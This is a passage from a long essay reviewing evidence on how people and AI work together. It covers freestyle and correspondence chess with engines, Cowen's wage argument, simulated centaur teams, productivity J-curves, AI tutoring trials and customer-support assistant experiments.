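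The findings on engine chess are the least secure. They are based on 122 games from three years, and the researchers could include the strength of the engine for only 74 of them. With so few games, and three quarters of them drawn, a moderate effect of chess skill would be hard to detect.

### Cowen's argument about wages

The economist Tyler Cowen used freestyle chess as a model for the labour market in *Average Is Over* (2013). He expected workers to fall increasingly into two groups, with few people left in the middle. Those whose skills complement intelligent machines would earn more, while those who compete with the machines or add nothing to them would do badly. According to a review in The American Interest (2013), Cowen thought that success in freestyle chess takes expertise in working with the computer more than profound skill at chess, and that the best players recognise their own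 limits.

Cowen's blog post *What are humans still good for?* (Marginal Revolution, 2013) listed several ways a person could still help an engine. The person could steer the search towards promising lines, decide how long to spend on a move, or set a trap in an opening that the opposing program was known to play. Cowen put the most emphasis on noticing where engines disagreed and having them search deeper, which is much of what Cramton and Stephen did.

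The chess evidence supports part of his argument well. Skill with machines was a separate ability that took time to acquire, and some people with modest traditional credentials had more of it than the experts did. Krakowski and colleagues also support his less comfortable claim that a traditional skill can lose nearly all its competitive value once everyone has the same cheap machine.

The inference from freestyle chess to wages is weaker. A tournament pays for rank, so someone wins the $10,000 even if no player improves on an engine. An employer can use the machine alone, and has a reason to pay a person only if that person adds something worth more than the wage. Cowen's argument therefore depends mainly on how teams compare with lone engines, where the chess evidence is thinnest. His prediction also holds only if skill with machines stays scarce. It was scarce among freestyle players,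 who learned through long experience and kept their methods to themselves, but an employer can train staff and share what works.

Cowen did not assume that the partnership would last. In the same post, two months after the book came out, he suggested that people might already have stopped adding anything to the engine's play in ninety-minute games, although they still seemed to help when players had a day for each move.

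## Chess after engines stopped needing help

In a 2013 post on Marginal Revolution, Cowen suggested that people might have stopped adding anything in ninety-minute games. He drew on a discussion among enthusiasts on RybkaForum, a website about computer chess. He wrote that the best teams had still been better than engines alone at that speed around 2008, and that people had been useless for some time in games of a minute or less. So the human contribution probably faded first in fast games and later in slow ones.

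Cowen expected that as engines improved, people would find it harder to help them in most of the ways he had listed. People could still look for disagreements between engines, but they would have to search deeper to find serious ones, and it would be harder to know which engine to trust. Cramton and Stephen had won in 2005 partly because they knew which mistakes each engine tended to make, and that knowledge loses its value when the mistakes disappear.

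A worker who adds nothing to output has zero marginal product. Cowen thought even the most talented players were approaching that point, and he imagined the same happening to someone who helps a program read medical scans. In his example, the person catches real mistakes for thirteen years, though improving on the computer takes longer each year, and eventually can't improve on it at all.

A forum discussion is weak evidence, and Cowen said his claims needed more systematic testing, but little has been done. The big freestyle series ended in 2008, too early to show the change. Ciancarini and Pareschi catalogued 84 chess studies from 2023 to 2026, and only seven evaluated synergy between people and AI.

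### A grandmaster and an old engine

In July 2014 the grandmaster Daniel Naroditsky played four games against Stockfish 5, rated 3290, with help from a 2008 version of Rybka, rated about 3050. The time limit was 45 minutes per game plus 30 seconds per move, and Stockfish had no stored opening moves. Naroditsky and Rybka lost three games and drew one, although he wrote in *Can A GM And Rybka Beat Stockfish?* that he had been almost sure they would be hard to beat.

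With a rating gap of 240 points, the Elo formula gives Rybka an expected score of 0.20 per game, or 0.8 points from four games. The team scored 0.5, which is about what Rybka might have managed alone, but four games are too few to show whether its human partner helped or hurt.

Both partners made mistakes. In the first game, Naroditsky followed Rybka's top suggestion and lost a pawn for nothing. In the second, he defended a blocked position for more than fifty moves, then grew tired and quickly played a losing move that Rybka had briefly rated best. In the third, he rejected Rybka's correct move and chose a bad one. The draw came when he ignored Rybka's objections to his opening and closed the position so completely that neither side could make progress. Stockfish still rated its position clearly better and moved its pieces back and forth for about fifty moves.

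The match could not show whether a grandmaster's help would improve the best engine's play, because the grandmaster was paired with the weaker engine. A reader asked in the comments on the article whether a grandmaster with Stockfish could beat Stockfish alone, which would have been the better experiment.

### Correspondence chess

In correspondence chess, players have days for each move. The International Correspondence Chess Federation (ICCF) lets them use engines, and its world championship finals give each player 50 days for every ten moves. If people can still improve on engines anywhere in chess, it should be in games like these.

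Jon Edwards, an American who won the 32nd world correspondence chess championship in 2022, was sure that human players could still contribute. Edwards (2023), in *USA's Jon Edwards Wins the ICCF World Championship*, described running two servers that could evaluate nearly 100 million positions a second, sometimes for days at a time. He still chose the plans and moves himself, and he made the engines examine lines they had rejected.

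His best example comes from a 2017 game against Evgeny Lobanov, then the Russian correspondence champion. On move 12, Edwards, playing White, moved a bishop to the square d3. The move seems to lose a piece, because Black can chase White's knight to the edge of the board and trap it there with a pawn. But White can then give up the bishop for a pawn next to Black's king, bring in the queen with check, and add a rook to the attack, after which Black cannot save the game.

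Engines started from the position before move 12 rejected the bishop move for days. When Edwards played the line forward to the sacrifice and restarted the engine there, it evaluated the position as winning for White. He suspected that engines avoided examining lines that looked lost early on. He knew where to look because he had written a book about this type of sacrifice. Lobanov did not see the danger until two moves later, when he chose another defence and lost anyway.

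Here the person found the idea and the engine confirmed it, which looks like synergy. But the winner chose this example himself, and nobody has counted how many of his ideas the engines correctly refuted. Edwards also wrote that he had beaten Lobanov partly because sanctions had kept Russian players from getting powerful computers.

Edwards thought the opportunities had since become much rarer. In *Artificial intelligence and correspondence chess* (Edwards, 2023), he wrote that the Lobanov game came before engines based on neural networks, which learn to judge positions from examples. He thought the main hope left for people might be slow manoeuvring in positions where the pawns are fixed.

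Edwards tried this against Sergey Osipov in the world championship final. He planned to force one of Black's pawns down the board over dozens of moves. The engines could not help much, because they gave more than a dozen moves the same score. By move 71 the pawn had advanced to b5. Edwards believed he could force it further, but that would have taken more than 50 moves without a capture or a pawn move, and the rules then allow a draw. He changed plans, and the game was drawn after 119 moves. Perhaps he understood the position better than the engines did, but the draw does not prove it. Tomas warned in *32nd World Correspondence Champion is an American*, on a computer chess forum, that new engines quickly refute wins that people once spent dozens of hours trying to prove.

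Edwards won the title with two wins and 14 draws. One win came from a clerical error, when his opponent apparently registered the wrong move. The other was against Steffen Bock, who lost 13 of his 16 games and, according to The Spectator's *Lengthy Correspondence* (2022), seems to have forfeited nearly all of them.

Three other players also had two wins and 14 draws. The tie-break gives more credit for beating opponents who score well, and Edwards won it by 68.25 to 68. All four players had beaten Bock, so the margin came from their other wins. Edwards had beaten the player who made the clerical error, who finished with 8 points, while his rivals had beaten players who finished with 7½. Silver (2022), in *Jon Edwards wins the 32nd World Correspondence Championship*, wrote that technical issues had decided the title more than pure skill.

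### When nearly every game is a draw

The Correspondence Chess League of America (CCLA) has published the results of the first 32 world finals. Two editions of the *Report of the Title Tournament Commissioner*, by the ICCF official Gian-Maria Tani, cover the next two finals (Tani, 2025, 2026).

| World final | Years | Draws | Games | Draw rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 1950–1953 | 22 | 85 | 26% |
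| 10th | 1978–1984 | 52 | 120 | 43% |
| 16th | 1999–2004 | 74 | 136 | 54% |
| 22nd | 2007–2010 | 80 | 136 | 59% |
| 25th | 2009–2013 | 90 | 120 | 75% |
| 27th | 2011–2014 | 120 | 136 | 88% |
| 30th | 2017–2019 | 127 | 136 | 93% |
| 32nd | 2020–2022 | 119 | 136 | 88% |
| 33rd | 2022–2025 | 126 | 136 | 93% |
| 34th, unfinished | 2024– | all so far | 54% finished by August 2026 | 100% |

The last few finals were even more drawish than the percentages suggest. Without Bock's games, the draw rate in the 32nd final was 97%. In the 33rd, all ten wins occurred because the former champion Aleksandr Dronov died during the event. The ten players who won those games had drawn all their others, and they now share the title. The 34th final had already started in December 2024, with only 15 players because the ICCF could not find 17 who were qualified and willing to play.

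Dronov's record is some of the best evidence that skill still mattered in the 2010s. He won the finals that began in 2007, 2011 and 2015. In the 2015 final he won three games and drew 13, according to ICCF's *World Championship 29 Final*. Luck is unlikely to explain three titles in fields of that size, though better hardware might. In *A 30 month tournament*, Fischer took the continuing success of certain players as proof that correspondence chess was more than copying engine moves.

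Draws are hard to interpret because they fit two explanations. People may add nothing, so that each game is really one excellent engine against another. Or people may still be useful but have almost no room to improve the result. Experts have long believed that chess is a draw if both sides play well enough. If they are right, even a superb player cannot win unless the opponent makes a losing mistake. No engine plays alone in these finals, so the results cannot distinguish between the two explanations.

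A hypothetical example shows the difficulty. Suppose that an engine makes a losing mistake in 20% of its games, that a person working with it can prevent half of those mistakes, and that the two sides never both make a losing mistake in the same game. The team would average 0.55 points per game against the engine alone. It would take about 120 games for that advantage to reach twice its standard error, a common threshold for ruling out luck.

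If a better engine made a losing mistake in only 1% of its games, and the person again prevented half of those mistakes, the team would average 0.5025, and the same test would take about 2,400 games. The person would be as good at catching mistakes as before, but would now gain only half a point in every 200 games. To anyone deciding whether to pay for that help, it would hardly matter whether the gain was small because the person had lost the skill or because the engine had improved.

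Organisers have tried to make the results more informative. *Not all draws are the same* (Nickel, 2025) put the draw rate at around 98% in many correspondence tournaments and announced a 78-game trial of a new scoring system. A win earns 5 points. In a draw, the player with more material at the end gets 3 points and the opponent gets 1, or each gets 2 if material is even. The ICCF has also tried starting games from unbalanced openings, as engine tournaments do. A contributor to Uski's forum thread *ICCF tries to value draws* said that otherwise "it would all be draws". Unbalanced openings could make a good test of synergy if engines were also allowed to enter alone.

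### Simulated teams

A simulation can avoid the shortage of decisive games by using weaker players, and it can measure how well each partner plays alone. In *Modeling the Centaur*, David Shoresh and Yonatan Loewenstein first paired a roughly 1900-rated version of Maia, the program that imitates human moves, with a version of Leela that was about equally strong. The team played 1,000 games against a weak setting of Stockfish. When Maia and Leela disagreed about a move, a third program, the manager, chose between their suggestions.

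| Who chose the moves | Average score per game |
|---|---|
| Leela alone | 0.352 |
| Maia alone | 0.400 |
| Team, with a strong engine as manager | 0.478 to 0.501 |
| Team, with a manager trained on this pair's results | 0.544 |
| Team, with a manager that simulated how the game would continue | 0.799 |

All three kinds of manager produced synergy. Having the strong engine search further ahead helped only a little, even though at its deepest setting it would have scored 0.942 playing the games itself. Shoresh and Loewenstein suggest that the engine was too strong to judge its partners well, because it favoured moves that it could have followed up but they could not. The trained manager was not given the suggested moves, but had learned in which positions each partner tended to do better.

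The researchers then replaced Leela with three successively stronger versions, and made Stockfish stronger to match. Both the strong engine and the trained manager still achieved synergy with the first version, but neither did with the other two. The manager that simulated the game still found a considerable advantage while rarely choosing Maia's moves. So Maia's moves could still help, but only in a few important positions, which the realistic managers could not identify.

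A real team could not reach the 0.799, because that manager could see how Stockfish would reply. With this foresight, it would probably benefit from almost any second suggestion, human or not. Maia also chose its moves without looking ahead, whereas a correspondence player can spend days testing ideas with an engine. The simulation makes it plausible that a person could have useful ideas and still fail to improve the team, but it cannot show when real grandmasters reached that point, because no people took part.

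### How far the chess result generalises

Gwern Branwen thought the lesson for other work should have been obvious. In a Reddit comment quoted by avturchin (2018) in *Gwern about centaurs*, he called it irresponsible of Cowen and others to reassure people with the example of centaurs, since there was no reason to expect engines to stop improving. He estimated that the centaur era lasted barely a decade in chess and a year at best in Go. According to the post's headline, which went further, no useful partnership between people and machines would last more than ten years.

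The ten-year figure is doubtful even for chess. Edwards found his bishop move 19 years after Kasparov and Topalov played with engines in León. How long people remained useful seems to have depended heavily on how much time they had for each move. Two board games are also a weak basis for a general limit.

A commenter objected that games with limited options and full information are a poor guide to human work as a whole. In *A New Useless Class?*, Collins also considers extrapolating from freestyle chess too simple. Branwen replied that Cowen and Kasparov had been happy to generalise from chess when they liked the conclusion. That is a fair criticism of them, but it doesn't show that other work resembles chess.

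The objection matters because a chess engine has all the information that the player has. The player can contribute only better judgement, and can no longer do so once the engine's judgement is better in every position. In many jobs, a worker also has information that the machine lacks, such as what a client said on the phone. That information can remain useful after the machine's judgement has overtaken the worker's, at least until someone gives it to the machine. Branwen's point about timing still holds, though. If machines improve quickly and people do not, a team's success today is weak evidence that its human member will still be needed in ten years.

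### Why people still watch human players

Top correspondence games may be some of the best chess ever played, but there is little money in them. Edwards advised anyone with ambitions in correspondence chess to retire first, because it was impossible to compete at his level and hold a job. He saw "no path to meaningful compensation" even for those who succeeded. One ICCF-listed event that ran from 2024 to 2026 offered €6,000 in total prizes, including €900 for first place. An officer of the ICCF estimated that its kind of chess appealed to no more than a few thousand people worldwide.

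Chess between unaided people has a larger following. According to the international chess federation, FIDE (2025), the 2025 World Cup began with 206 players, and 10,000 viewers voted in an unofficial poll during that year's Women's World Cup final on who would win. The total audience was probably larger, since the poll counted only those who voted.

These viewers cannot be watching mainly for the quality of the moves, because a free engine on a laptop plays better than either finalist. They want to see who will win, and part of the interest is that both players can make mistakes. In Conversations with Tyler's *Garry Kasparov on AI, Chess, and the Future of Creativity*, Kasparov called human chess "a form of psychological warfare". He said players sometimes look for a move that is not objectively the best because it may trouble a particular opponent. Human error also helps to produce a winner.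 Both 2025 finals went to faster tie-break games after the slow games were drawn, and people make more mistakes when they have less time.

Teaching has also survived. On the morning Edwards learned he was world champion, he had hours of chess classes to teach and no time to celebrate.

Demand for human play depends on whether people can tell that a person chose the moves. At a tournament hall, officials can watch the players. Online events need other safeguards, and the staff of one women's festival included a fair play specialist, according to FIDE's *Queen's Online Chess Festival 2026 sets new participation record* (2026). Checking is harder in correspondence chess, where people play at home for months or years. The CCLA offers games without engines and uses statistics to look for cheating. The ICCF's rules committee discussed a separate division that would ban engines, but the idea did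 not win majority support, according to the ICCF's *Report of the Rules Director*.

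## Investing in people and tools: chess, Go, schools and firms

Human help no longer improves a chess engine's play, but players still train with engines, and many play better as a result. This fits an argument economists often make about AI in general, that a new machine brings little benefit by itself and large gains come only after people have learned to work with it and firms have reorganised around it. On this view, those who invest most in skill and tools will gain most, much as Cowen expected of workers who were good with machines.

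The argument includes two claims that need separate evidence: that AI, with enough investment, makes people more skilled, and that somebody will keep paying for those skills. A student could learn a lot of mathematics from an AI tutor and then find that employers use machines to do it.

### The race between education and technology

One source of the argument is *The Race between Education and Technology* (2008), by the economists Claudia Goldin and Lawrence Katz. They studied the college premium, which is the extra pay that American graduates earn over workers with less education. New technology raises employers' demand for graduates, while colleges raise the supply, and the premium depends on which grows faster:

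growth of the premium = (growth of demand − growth of supply) / σ.

Demand and supply here are for graduates relative to other workers, and σ is the elasticity of substitution between the two groups. Goldin and Katz put it at about 1.64. Between 1960 and 1980, supply grew by 3.8% a year and demand by 3.7%, so the premium hardly moved. Between 1980 and 2005, demand grew by 3.5% a year but supply by only 2.0%, and the premium rose by 0.9% a year. The premium rose because growth in education had slowed, not because technology had sped up, so the natural remedy was to educate more people.

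Goldin and Katz inferred demand from supply and the premium, using the formula. Their figures therefore describe how strongly past technology favoured graduates, and AI need not do the same. If AI cut the growth of demand to 1% a year while supply kept growing at 2%, the premium would fall by about 0.6% a year, and sending more people to college would make it fall faster. The race is a good argument for education only as long as technology complements what colleges teach.

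### The productivity J-curve

The other source, *The Productivity J-Curve* (2021) by Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson, is about general-purpose technologies such as steam power, electricity and computers, which have uses in most industries. To get much out of one, a firm has to redesign its work, retrain its staff and often change what it sells. This effort creates a lasting asset, but company accounts and national statistics mostly treat it as an ordinary cost because the asset is invisible and hard to sell.

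A small example shows how this affects the statistics. A firm has 100 workers, and each makes one unit of goods a year. For two years it takes ten of them off production to redesign the work around a new machine. In the third year they return to production, and the firm makes 115 units.

| Year | Workers making goods | Workers reorganising | Goods per worker | Goods plus unmeasured investment, per worker |
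|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 90 | 10 | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 90 | 10 | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 100 | 0 | 1.15 | 1.15 |

Measured productivity dips and then climbs above its old level, roughly in the shape of a J. In years 1 and 2 the statistics understate what the workers produce. In year 3 the whole improvement is recorded as greater efficiency, although part of it is the return on two years of unrecorded investment. Across an economy, official figures are too low while the unmeasured investment grows faster than the stock of assets it has built, and too high later. Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson estimated that American productivity at the end of 2017 would have been 15.9% above the official level if the statistics had included the hidden assets that went with computer hardware and software.

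Economists usually illustrate the delay with electricity, following Paul David's *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990). In a steam-powered factory, one engine turned overhead shafts, and belts carried the power to each machine. Machines had to stand near the shafts, and owners built upwards to keep the shafts short. Many of the first factories to buy an electric motor used it to turn the same shafts and gained little. The bigger gains came when each machine got its own motor, because owners could then line up machines in the order of the work, put them in cheap single-storey buildings, and stop one without stopping the rest.

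That required new factories, and engineers who had learned to design them. Edison's first generating stations opened in the early 1880s, but in 1899 electric motors still supplied less than 5% of the mechanical power in American factories. They took about two more decades to reach half. Manufacturing productivity grew much faster in the 1920s, and David linked about half of the acceleration to the spread of electric motors.

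McElheran, Yang and colleagues looked for the same J-curve in AI adoption, using Census Bureau data on American manufacturers from 2017 and 2021. In *The Rise of Industrial AI in America* (2025), they report that factories which adopted AI lost productivity and profit at first, and that older businesses lost the most. About a third of the loss in older factories was associated with abandoning structured management practices, which suggests that those practices had been useful. Early adopters that survived grew faster later, but this overstates the benefit of adoption because it leaves out those that did not survive.

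The J-curve is hard to test while it is happening, because wasted money also produces a dip. It is a theory of output and doesn't predict who gets the gains. The factories that adopted AI also shed workers. When firms reorganise around a machine, some of their investment goes into ways of needing fewer people.

### Learning from stronger machines in chess and Go

Board games offer the longest record of what people learn from machines. In *Training with AI*, Gaessler and Piezunka (2023) studied over 20,000 chess players and 500,000 tournament games between 1970 and 2000. Western Europeans could buy chess computers from 1977, but Soviet players mostly could not until 1989, because of a trade embargo and the lack of a competitive Soviet product. Western players pulled ahead after 1977 and lost their lead after 1989, as expected if the computers helped.

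Access to chess computers raised players' ratings by about 11 Elo points on average. That lifts a player's expected score against a previously equal opponent from 0.500 to 0.516. The average covers everyone in a region, including people who never bought a computer, so those who trained with one probably gained more.

A lot else changed in the Soviet Union around 1989, so comparisons among players with the same access to computers are more persuasive. Players benefited mainly when the best computer on sale was stronger than they were, so in the early years it was mainly weaker players who benefited. Players also benefited more in countries with few chess events, where human opponents were hard to find. Early computers were more useful for practising with the white pieces, and players seem to have improved more with white than with black, though this difference could be chance.

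Players with access to a chess computer were less successful at punishing an opponent's blunders. Gaessler and Piezunka think this is because people blunder when they are tired or distracted, while computers are consistent, so players who trained against computers got little practice at spotting such mistakes. Employers who train staff on simulated customers or negotiators might want to build mistakes into the simulation.

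Superhuman programs appeared suddenly in Go. Shin and colleagues (2023), in *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty*, used one to evaluate 5.8 million moves that professionals played from 1950 to 2021. Move quality rose significantly after such programs appeared. Players also made more moves that nobody had recorded before, and these new moves were better than earlier ones. It is unclear how many of them the players invented, because a move copied from a program would count as new the first time a professional played it.

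A natural experiment gives better evidence than timing alone that the programs caused the improvement. *Computers and chess masters*, which reviews the Go research, reports that players serving in the Korean army had no access to the new programs and did not improve significantly, while their peers outside did. The gains levelled off in less than two years at about two percentage points of decision quality, and were larger for younger players. In elite chess, by contrast, quality across more than 11 million decisions rose fairly steadily for four decades, with no sudden jump when neural-network engines appeared. Perhaps chess players had already learned much of what machines could teach them.

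Players in these studies learned what they could through practice. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) tried to extract knowledge from AlphaZero and teach it to players deliberately. AlphaZero had learned chess by playing itself. The researchers searched its neural network for patterns of activity that corresponded to plans, and kept those that did not appear in human games and that another program could learn from examples. They used these patterns to make puzzles for four grandmasters, all rated above 2600.

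Each grandmaster solved one set of puzzles unaided, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and then tried new puzzles on the same ideas. In one puzzle, AlphaZero moved a bishop to a square where a pawn could chase it away, because the pawn's advance would weaken the black king's position. This weakness made a queen sacrifice possible several moves later. The grandmaster had chosen a more natural bishop move and called AlphaZero's clever.

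All four grandmasters improved, by between 6 and 42 percentage points. Each test had only 12 or 16 puzzles, so the largest gain was from none right to five and the smallest was one extra puzzle. Their combined score rose from 13 correct out of 52 to 24. Nobody took both tests without the lesson in between, so an easier second set could also explain the gains. One grandmaster failed to pick up a concept, finding AlphaZero's move before the lesson and missing it afterwards. In a later version of the paper, Schut, Tomasev and colleagues (2025) called the human study preliminary, which seems right. But the results make it plausible that even the best people in a field can learn from a machine far stronger than they are.

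People can become more skilled by learning from machines that beat them. How much that skill helps them depends on the rules of the contest. Better players win more tournaments when engines are banned. But Krakowski and colleagues found that a high chess rating brought almost no advantage in games where both sides could consult an engine. Most jobs are like those games in that employers have no rule against using AI.

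Even in unaided chess, part of what one player gained from training was another player's loss. The Western players' 11-point lead over Soviet players who lacked the computers disappeared once both sides had them. Prize money does not grow when everybody plays better. Most work is less competitive than chess, and a better-trained nurse is useful even if all other nurses have the same training. But when a worker learns to use AI in the hope of higher pay, the raise often depends partly on other workers not learning it.

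### What the tutoring trials found

Most investment in human capital takes place in schools, and AI could make that investment much cheaper because a conversation with an AI tutor costs almost nothing. The best one-to-one human tutoring raises achievement by about a third of a standard deviation or more, but it often costs several thousand dollars per student per year.

A trial of such a tutor has to test students without it, since otherwise it measures only how well they perform with help. *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning* (Bastani and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in high-school mathematics. Students with an ordinary GPT-4 chatbot did 48% better on practice problems than classmates without one, but 17% worse than those classmates on an exam taken without the chatbot. A version designed to give hints avoided the harm.

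Three randomised trials reported in 2026 tested AI tutors in ordinary teaching, with quite different results. Google and Fab AI's *Teaching with Gemini* (2026) reported the most positive results, from a trial of 1,763 students in 48 classrooms at 12 schools in Sierra Leone. Within each school and grade, half of the mathematics classes used Google's Gemini tutor in two of their four weekly lessons for eight weeks. Students shared a device in pairs, and their teachers set the goals, wrote opening prompts and led a discussion afterwards. Teachers in the other classes received the same training but taught as usual.

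The Gemini classes gained 0.26 standard deviations, enough to move a student from the middle of the group to the 60th percentile. Google estimates that this equals more than a year of typical progress in poorer countries. The 95% confidence interval is wide, from 0.03 to 0.49. Google was evaluating its own product, although an outside organisation wrote and ran the tests.

Students who started out stronger gained more. The estimates imply a gain of about 0.45 standard deviations for a student who started one standard deviation above average, and about 0.06 for one who started one standard deviation below. In this trial, AI complemented skill that students already had. Google and Fab AI regard this gap as a problem to solve, and suspect that reading ability, familiarity with computers and motivation held the weaker students back.

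Oreopoulos and Low (2026), in *One Click Away*, report a two-year trial in 18 Tennessee middle schools that included only students who were behind in mathematics. In randomly chosen grades, these students spent their daily remedial sessions on Khan Academy, an online practice platform, with its AI tutor, Khanmigo. In the other grades, remedial students had their usual mix of teaching and other software. Assignment to the program raised achievement by 0.06 to 0.08 standard deviations over a school year, and a full year of active participation raised it by an estimated 0.14. Earlier research had found about the same gain per hour from Khan Academy without an AI tutor.

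The way students used Khanmigo may explain this. Almost all tried it at least once, but the median student wrote to it on only a third of practice days, and in 17% of the exercise sessions that contained a mistake. Only about one message in seven included a mathematical question or a step of reasoning. Most of the rest were one- or two-word answers, or clicks on a suggested prompt. Oreopoulos told Chalkbeat that the tutor was ready for keen students, but "most students don't use it that way". At about $15 per student per year, the program was still good value, though most of the value probably came from the practice.

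The third trial found that access to an AI tutor lowered students' grades. In *The Effects of Access to a Course-Integrated AI Tutor on Student Performance*, Liu, Sweet and colleagues studied 2,379 students and 30 instructors at a large American public university in the autumn of 2025. They randomly chose which instructors' sections would get a tutor built on GPT-4o that drew on the course materials. Among sections of the same course, access lowered final grades by 0.37 SD. Across all the courses, the estimated drop was 0.29 SD, with less certainty. Grades fell more than twice as much for first-generation students, whose parents had not been to college, as for other students.

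Among students with the tutor, recorded participation in online discussions, assignments and quizzes also fell, by 0.90 SD. About 74% of their requests to the tutor were for information, explanations or solutions, 11% were for practice or test preparation, and fewer than 1% were for feedback on their own work. If the final grade gave credit for participation, some of the fall in grades could reflect missed work rather than a lack of knowledge.

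A month later, *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (Li, Bray and colleagues, 2026) reported the opposite result. The researchers invited instructors in statistics, data analysis and similar subjects to build whatever AI tools they thought their classes needed, with technical help. Some built coaches that asked questions before giving answers, and others built simulated clients whom students had to interview. The researchers randomly assigned classes to start using the tools immediately or a term later, and compared each class with its results from earlier years. Scores on exams taken without AI, mostly in person and on paper, rose by 0.26 SD when classes were weighted equally and by 0.32 SD when students were.

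Li and colleagues attribute the difference from earlier trials to the instructors, who knew their students and kept refining the tools. That is plausible but can't be the full explanation, because the instructors in the trial that found harm also chose the tutor's course materials and could switch the tutor between direct instruction and a tutoring mode. The two trials also used different measures, course grades in one and supervised exams in the other. The classes in the 19-university trial built so many kinds of tool that the researchers could not tell which worked.

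Restricting the tutor does not always help either. Fischer, Rau and Rilke (2025), in *AI Tutoring Enhances Student Learning Without Crowding Out Reading Effort*, gave 334 university students a textbook to study for an exam with money at stake. Access to an AI tutor raised scores by 0.23 standard deviations, and students who could use it from the start did better than those who first had to read alone. The money and the short text may have kept students from using the tutor to avoid the work.

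In one respect the trials fit the investment argument, since access to the same sort of machine produced anything from a sizeable gain to a sizeable loss. A trial in India comes closer to isolating the effect of the investment. All 83 schools already had Khan Academy, and Oreopoulos, Keyes-Krysakowski and Agarwal varied only how much help the schools received in using it. They describe the learning gains as "massive" in the title of their paper, *How In-School Supervised Ed-Tech Support Produces Massive Learning Gains*. In a smaller experiment, reported in *Making AI Tutoring Productive*, Oreopoulos, Liut and colleagues (2026) got their most encouraging results when they built the AI into a routine that required students to master each exercise, though even those gains were only marginally significant.

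None of these trials followed students into work, so they are evidence about skill but not about pay. One experiment does bear on tutors' pay. *StudentBench* (2026) randomly assigned students from all majors to an AI tutor, a human tutor or no tutoring, and measured how much they improved on material from the GRE, a test for admission to graduate school. The AI and human tutors produced equivalent gains. If that holds in longer courses, AI tutors would complement students' investment in skill by making it far cheaper. They would also substitute for human tutors' investment in their own skills, so people who teach for standardised tests would find it harder to charge several thousand dollars a year.

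### Training workers to use AI

A randomised trial has also tested an AI assistant for teachers. According to the think tank FutureEd, students whose teachers had access to the assistant felt less motivated to learn, and those whose teachers were already weak also scored lower on standardised final exams. Alp Sungu, the lead author, suspected that teachers were using AI "as a crutch" and delegating work they should have done themselves. The Sierra Leone teachers used AI in a lesson structure that they had practised and that left them plenty to do, but the two trials differ in too many other ways to show that this structure explains the different results.

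*Mapping AI into Production* (2026), by Hyunjin Kim, Dahyeon Kim and Rembrand Koning, reports the most relevant experiment for firms, which involved 515 young, fast-growing companies. The researchers showed some of them how other firms had reorganised their work around AI, and left the rest to find uses for themselves. The firms that saw the examples found 44% more uses and earned about 1.9 times as much revenue. Revenue varies widely among start-ups, so I would treat the revenue figure as the less reliable of the two. The experiment supports the J-curve's central claim, that knowing how to reorganise is scarce and valuable even when everyone can buy the technology. The investment paid off for the owners but did not lead to new jobs, as the more successful firms did not want more workers.

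PwC's 2025 *Global AI Jobs Barometer* compared job advertisements in the same occupations and found that those asking for AI skills offered 56% more pay. The advertisements don't show how much of the difference is due to AI skills, because firms that ask for them may pay better anyway or want candidates who are stronger in other ways. Even if AI skills accounted for the whole premium, it would partly reflect how few people have them. Goldin and Katz's reasoning implies that the premium should shrink as more people acquire the skills, unless demand keeps growing as fast.

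Who pays for the training is also an old problem. Gary Becker's *Human Capital* (1964) distinguished skills useful to one firm from skills useful to many. A firm has little reason to pay for the second kind, because a trained worker can leave for a competitor or demand a higher wage to stay. Knowing how to get good work out of a widely used AI model is a highly portable skill. Firms used to get around the problem partly by paying juniors less while they learned, but that arrangement weakens if AI takes over the simple tasks that made juniors worth hiring.

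## Experiments in customer support and consulting

AI makes junior workers less useful if it does the simple tasks they used to do, and more useful if it gives them knowledge that only senior workers had. In most of the early workplace experiments with generative AI, which writes text and code, the weakest workers gained most. In an experiment with business owners in Kenya, the strongest gained most.

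### Support agents

In *Generative AI at Work* (2023), Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond studied 5,172 agents who gave technical support by chat for a large software company. Most worked from the Philippines and answered questions from small American businesses. A typical chat took about 40 minutes, most of it spent working out what was wrong. From late 2020, the company gave some agents an assistant built on OpenAI's language model GPT-3. The assistant suggested replies and linked to technical documents, which agents could use or ignore.

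Agents had to attend a training session before using the assistant, and only two people ran the sessions, so members of the same team started at different times. The researchers used these differences to estimate the assistant's effect. It raised the number of problems agents resolved per hour by 0.30, from 1.97, a gain of 15%. Managers chose who went first, which could have biased the estimate, but a check based on when each team started found effects at least as large.

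With the AI assistant, the least skilled fifth of agents resolved 36% more problems an hour. The most skilled fifth resolved no more than before, and the quality of their work fell slightly. Agents with two months' experience who had the assistant did as well as agents with more than six months' experience who didn't.

This is probably because the assistant passed on the best agents' methods. Its developer had trained it on past chats and given extra weight to those of top performers. It therefore showed new agents questions and phrases that had worked for top performers, who mostly knew these ideas already. After getting the assistant, weaker agents began to write more like stronger ones. The assistant also saved the largest share of time on moderately rare problems, perhaps because agents already knew how to handle the common ones.

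The agents seem to have kept some of this knowledge. During software outages, those who had followed its suggestions closely still finished chats faster than before they had it, while those who had mostly ignored it did not. By contrast, the high-school students who practised with an ordinary chatbot did worse in exams afterwards. However, outages were rare, and the researchers could measure only how long chats took during them, not whether the agents solved the problem.

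The Chinese online retailer Alibaba tested a similar tool in a randomised trial in early 2024. *Generative AI in Action* (Ni, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports the results for 5,940 agents with less than a year in the job, who dealt with refunds, exchanges and late deliveries. About half got an assistant that suggested what the customer's problem was and how to handle it. Over four weeks, agents with the assistant identified problems 7.9% faster, but whole chats were only 1.1% shorter. Customer ratings rose by 0.04 on a five-point scale. Customers were just as likely to come back with the same problem within three days, presumably because the assistant did not change what company rules allowed agents to offer.

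Again, the weaker agents gained more. Access to the assistant shortened chats by 5.7% in the fifth of agents with the lowest earlier ratings and had no clear effect in the top fifth. It raised ratings by an estimated 0.81 points in the bottom fifth and lowered them by an estimated 0.28 in the top fifth, whose customers also came back slightly more often. Top agents who used the assistant spent more time in other chats and answered more slowly. Ni and colleagues think the assistant disrupted routines that already worked.

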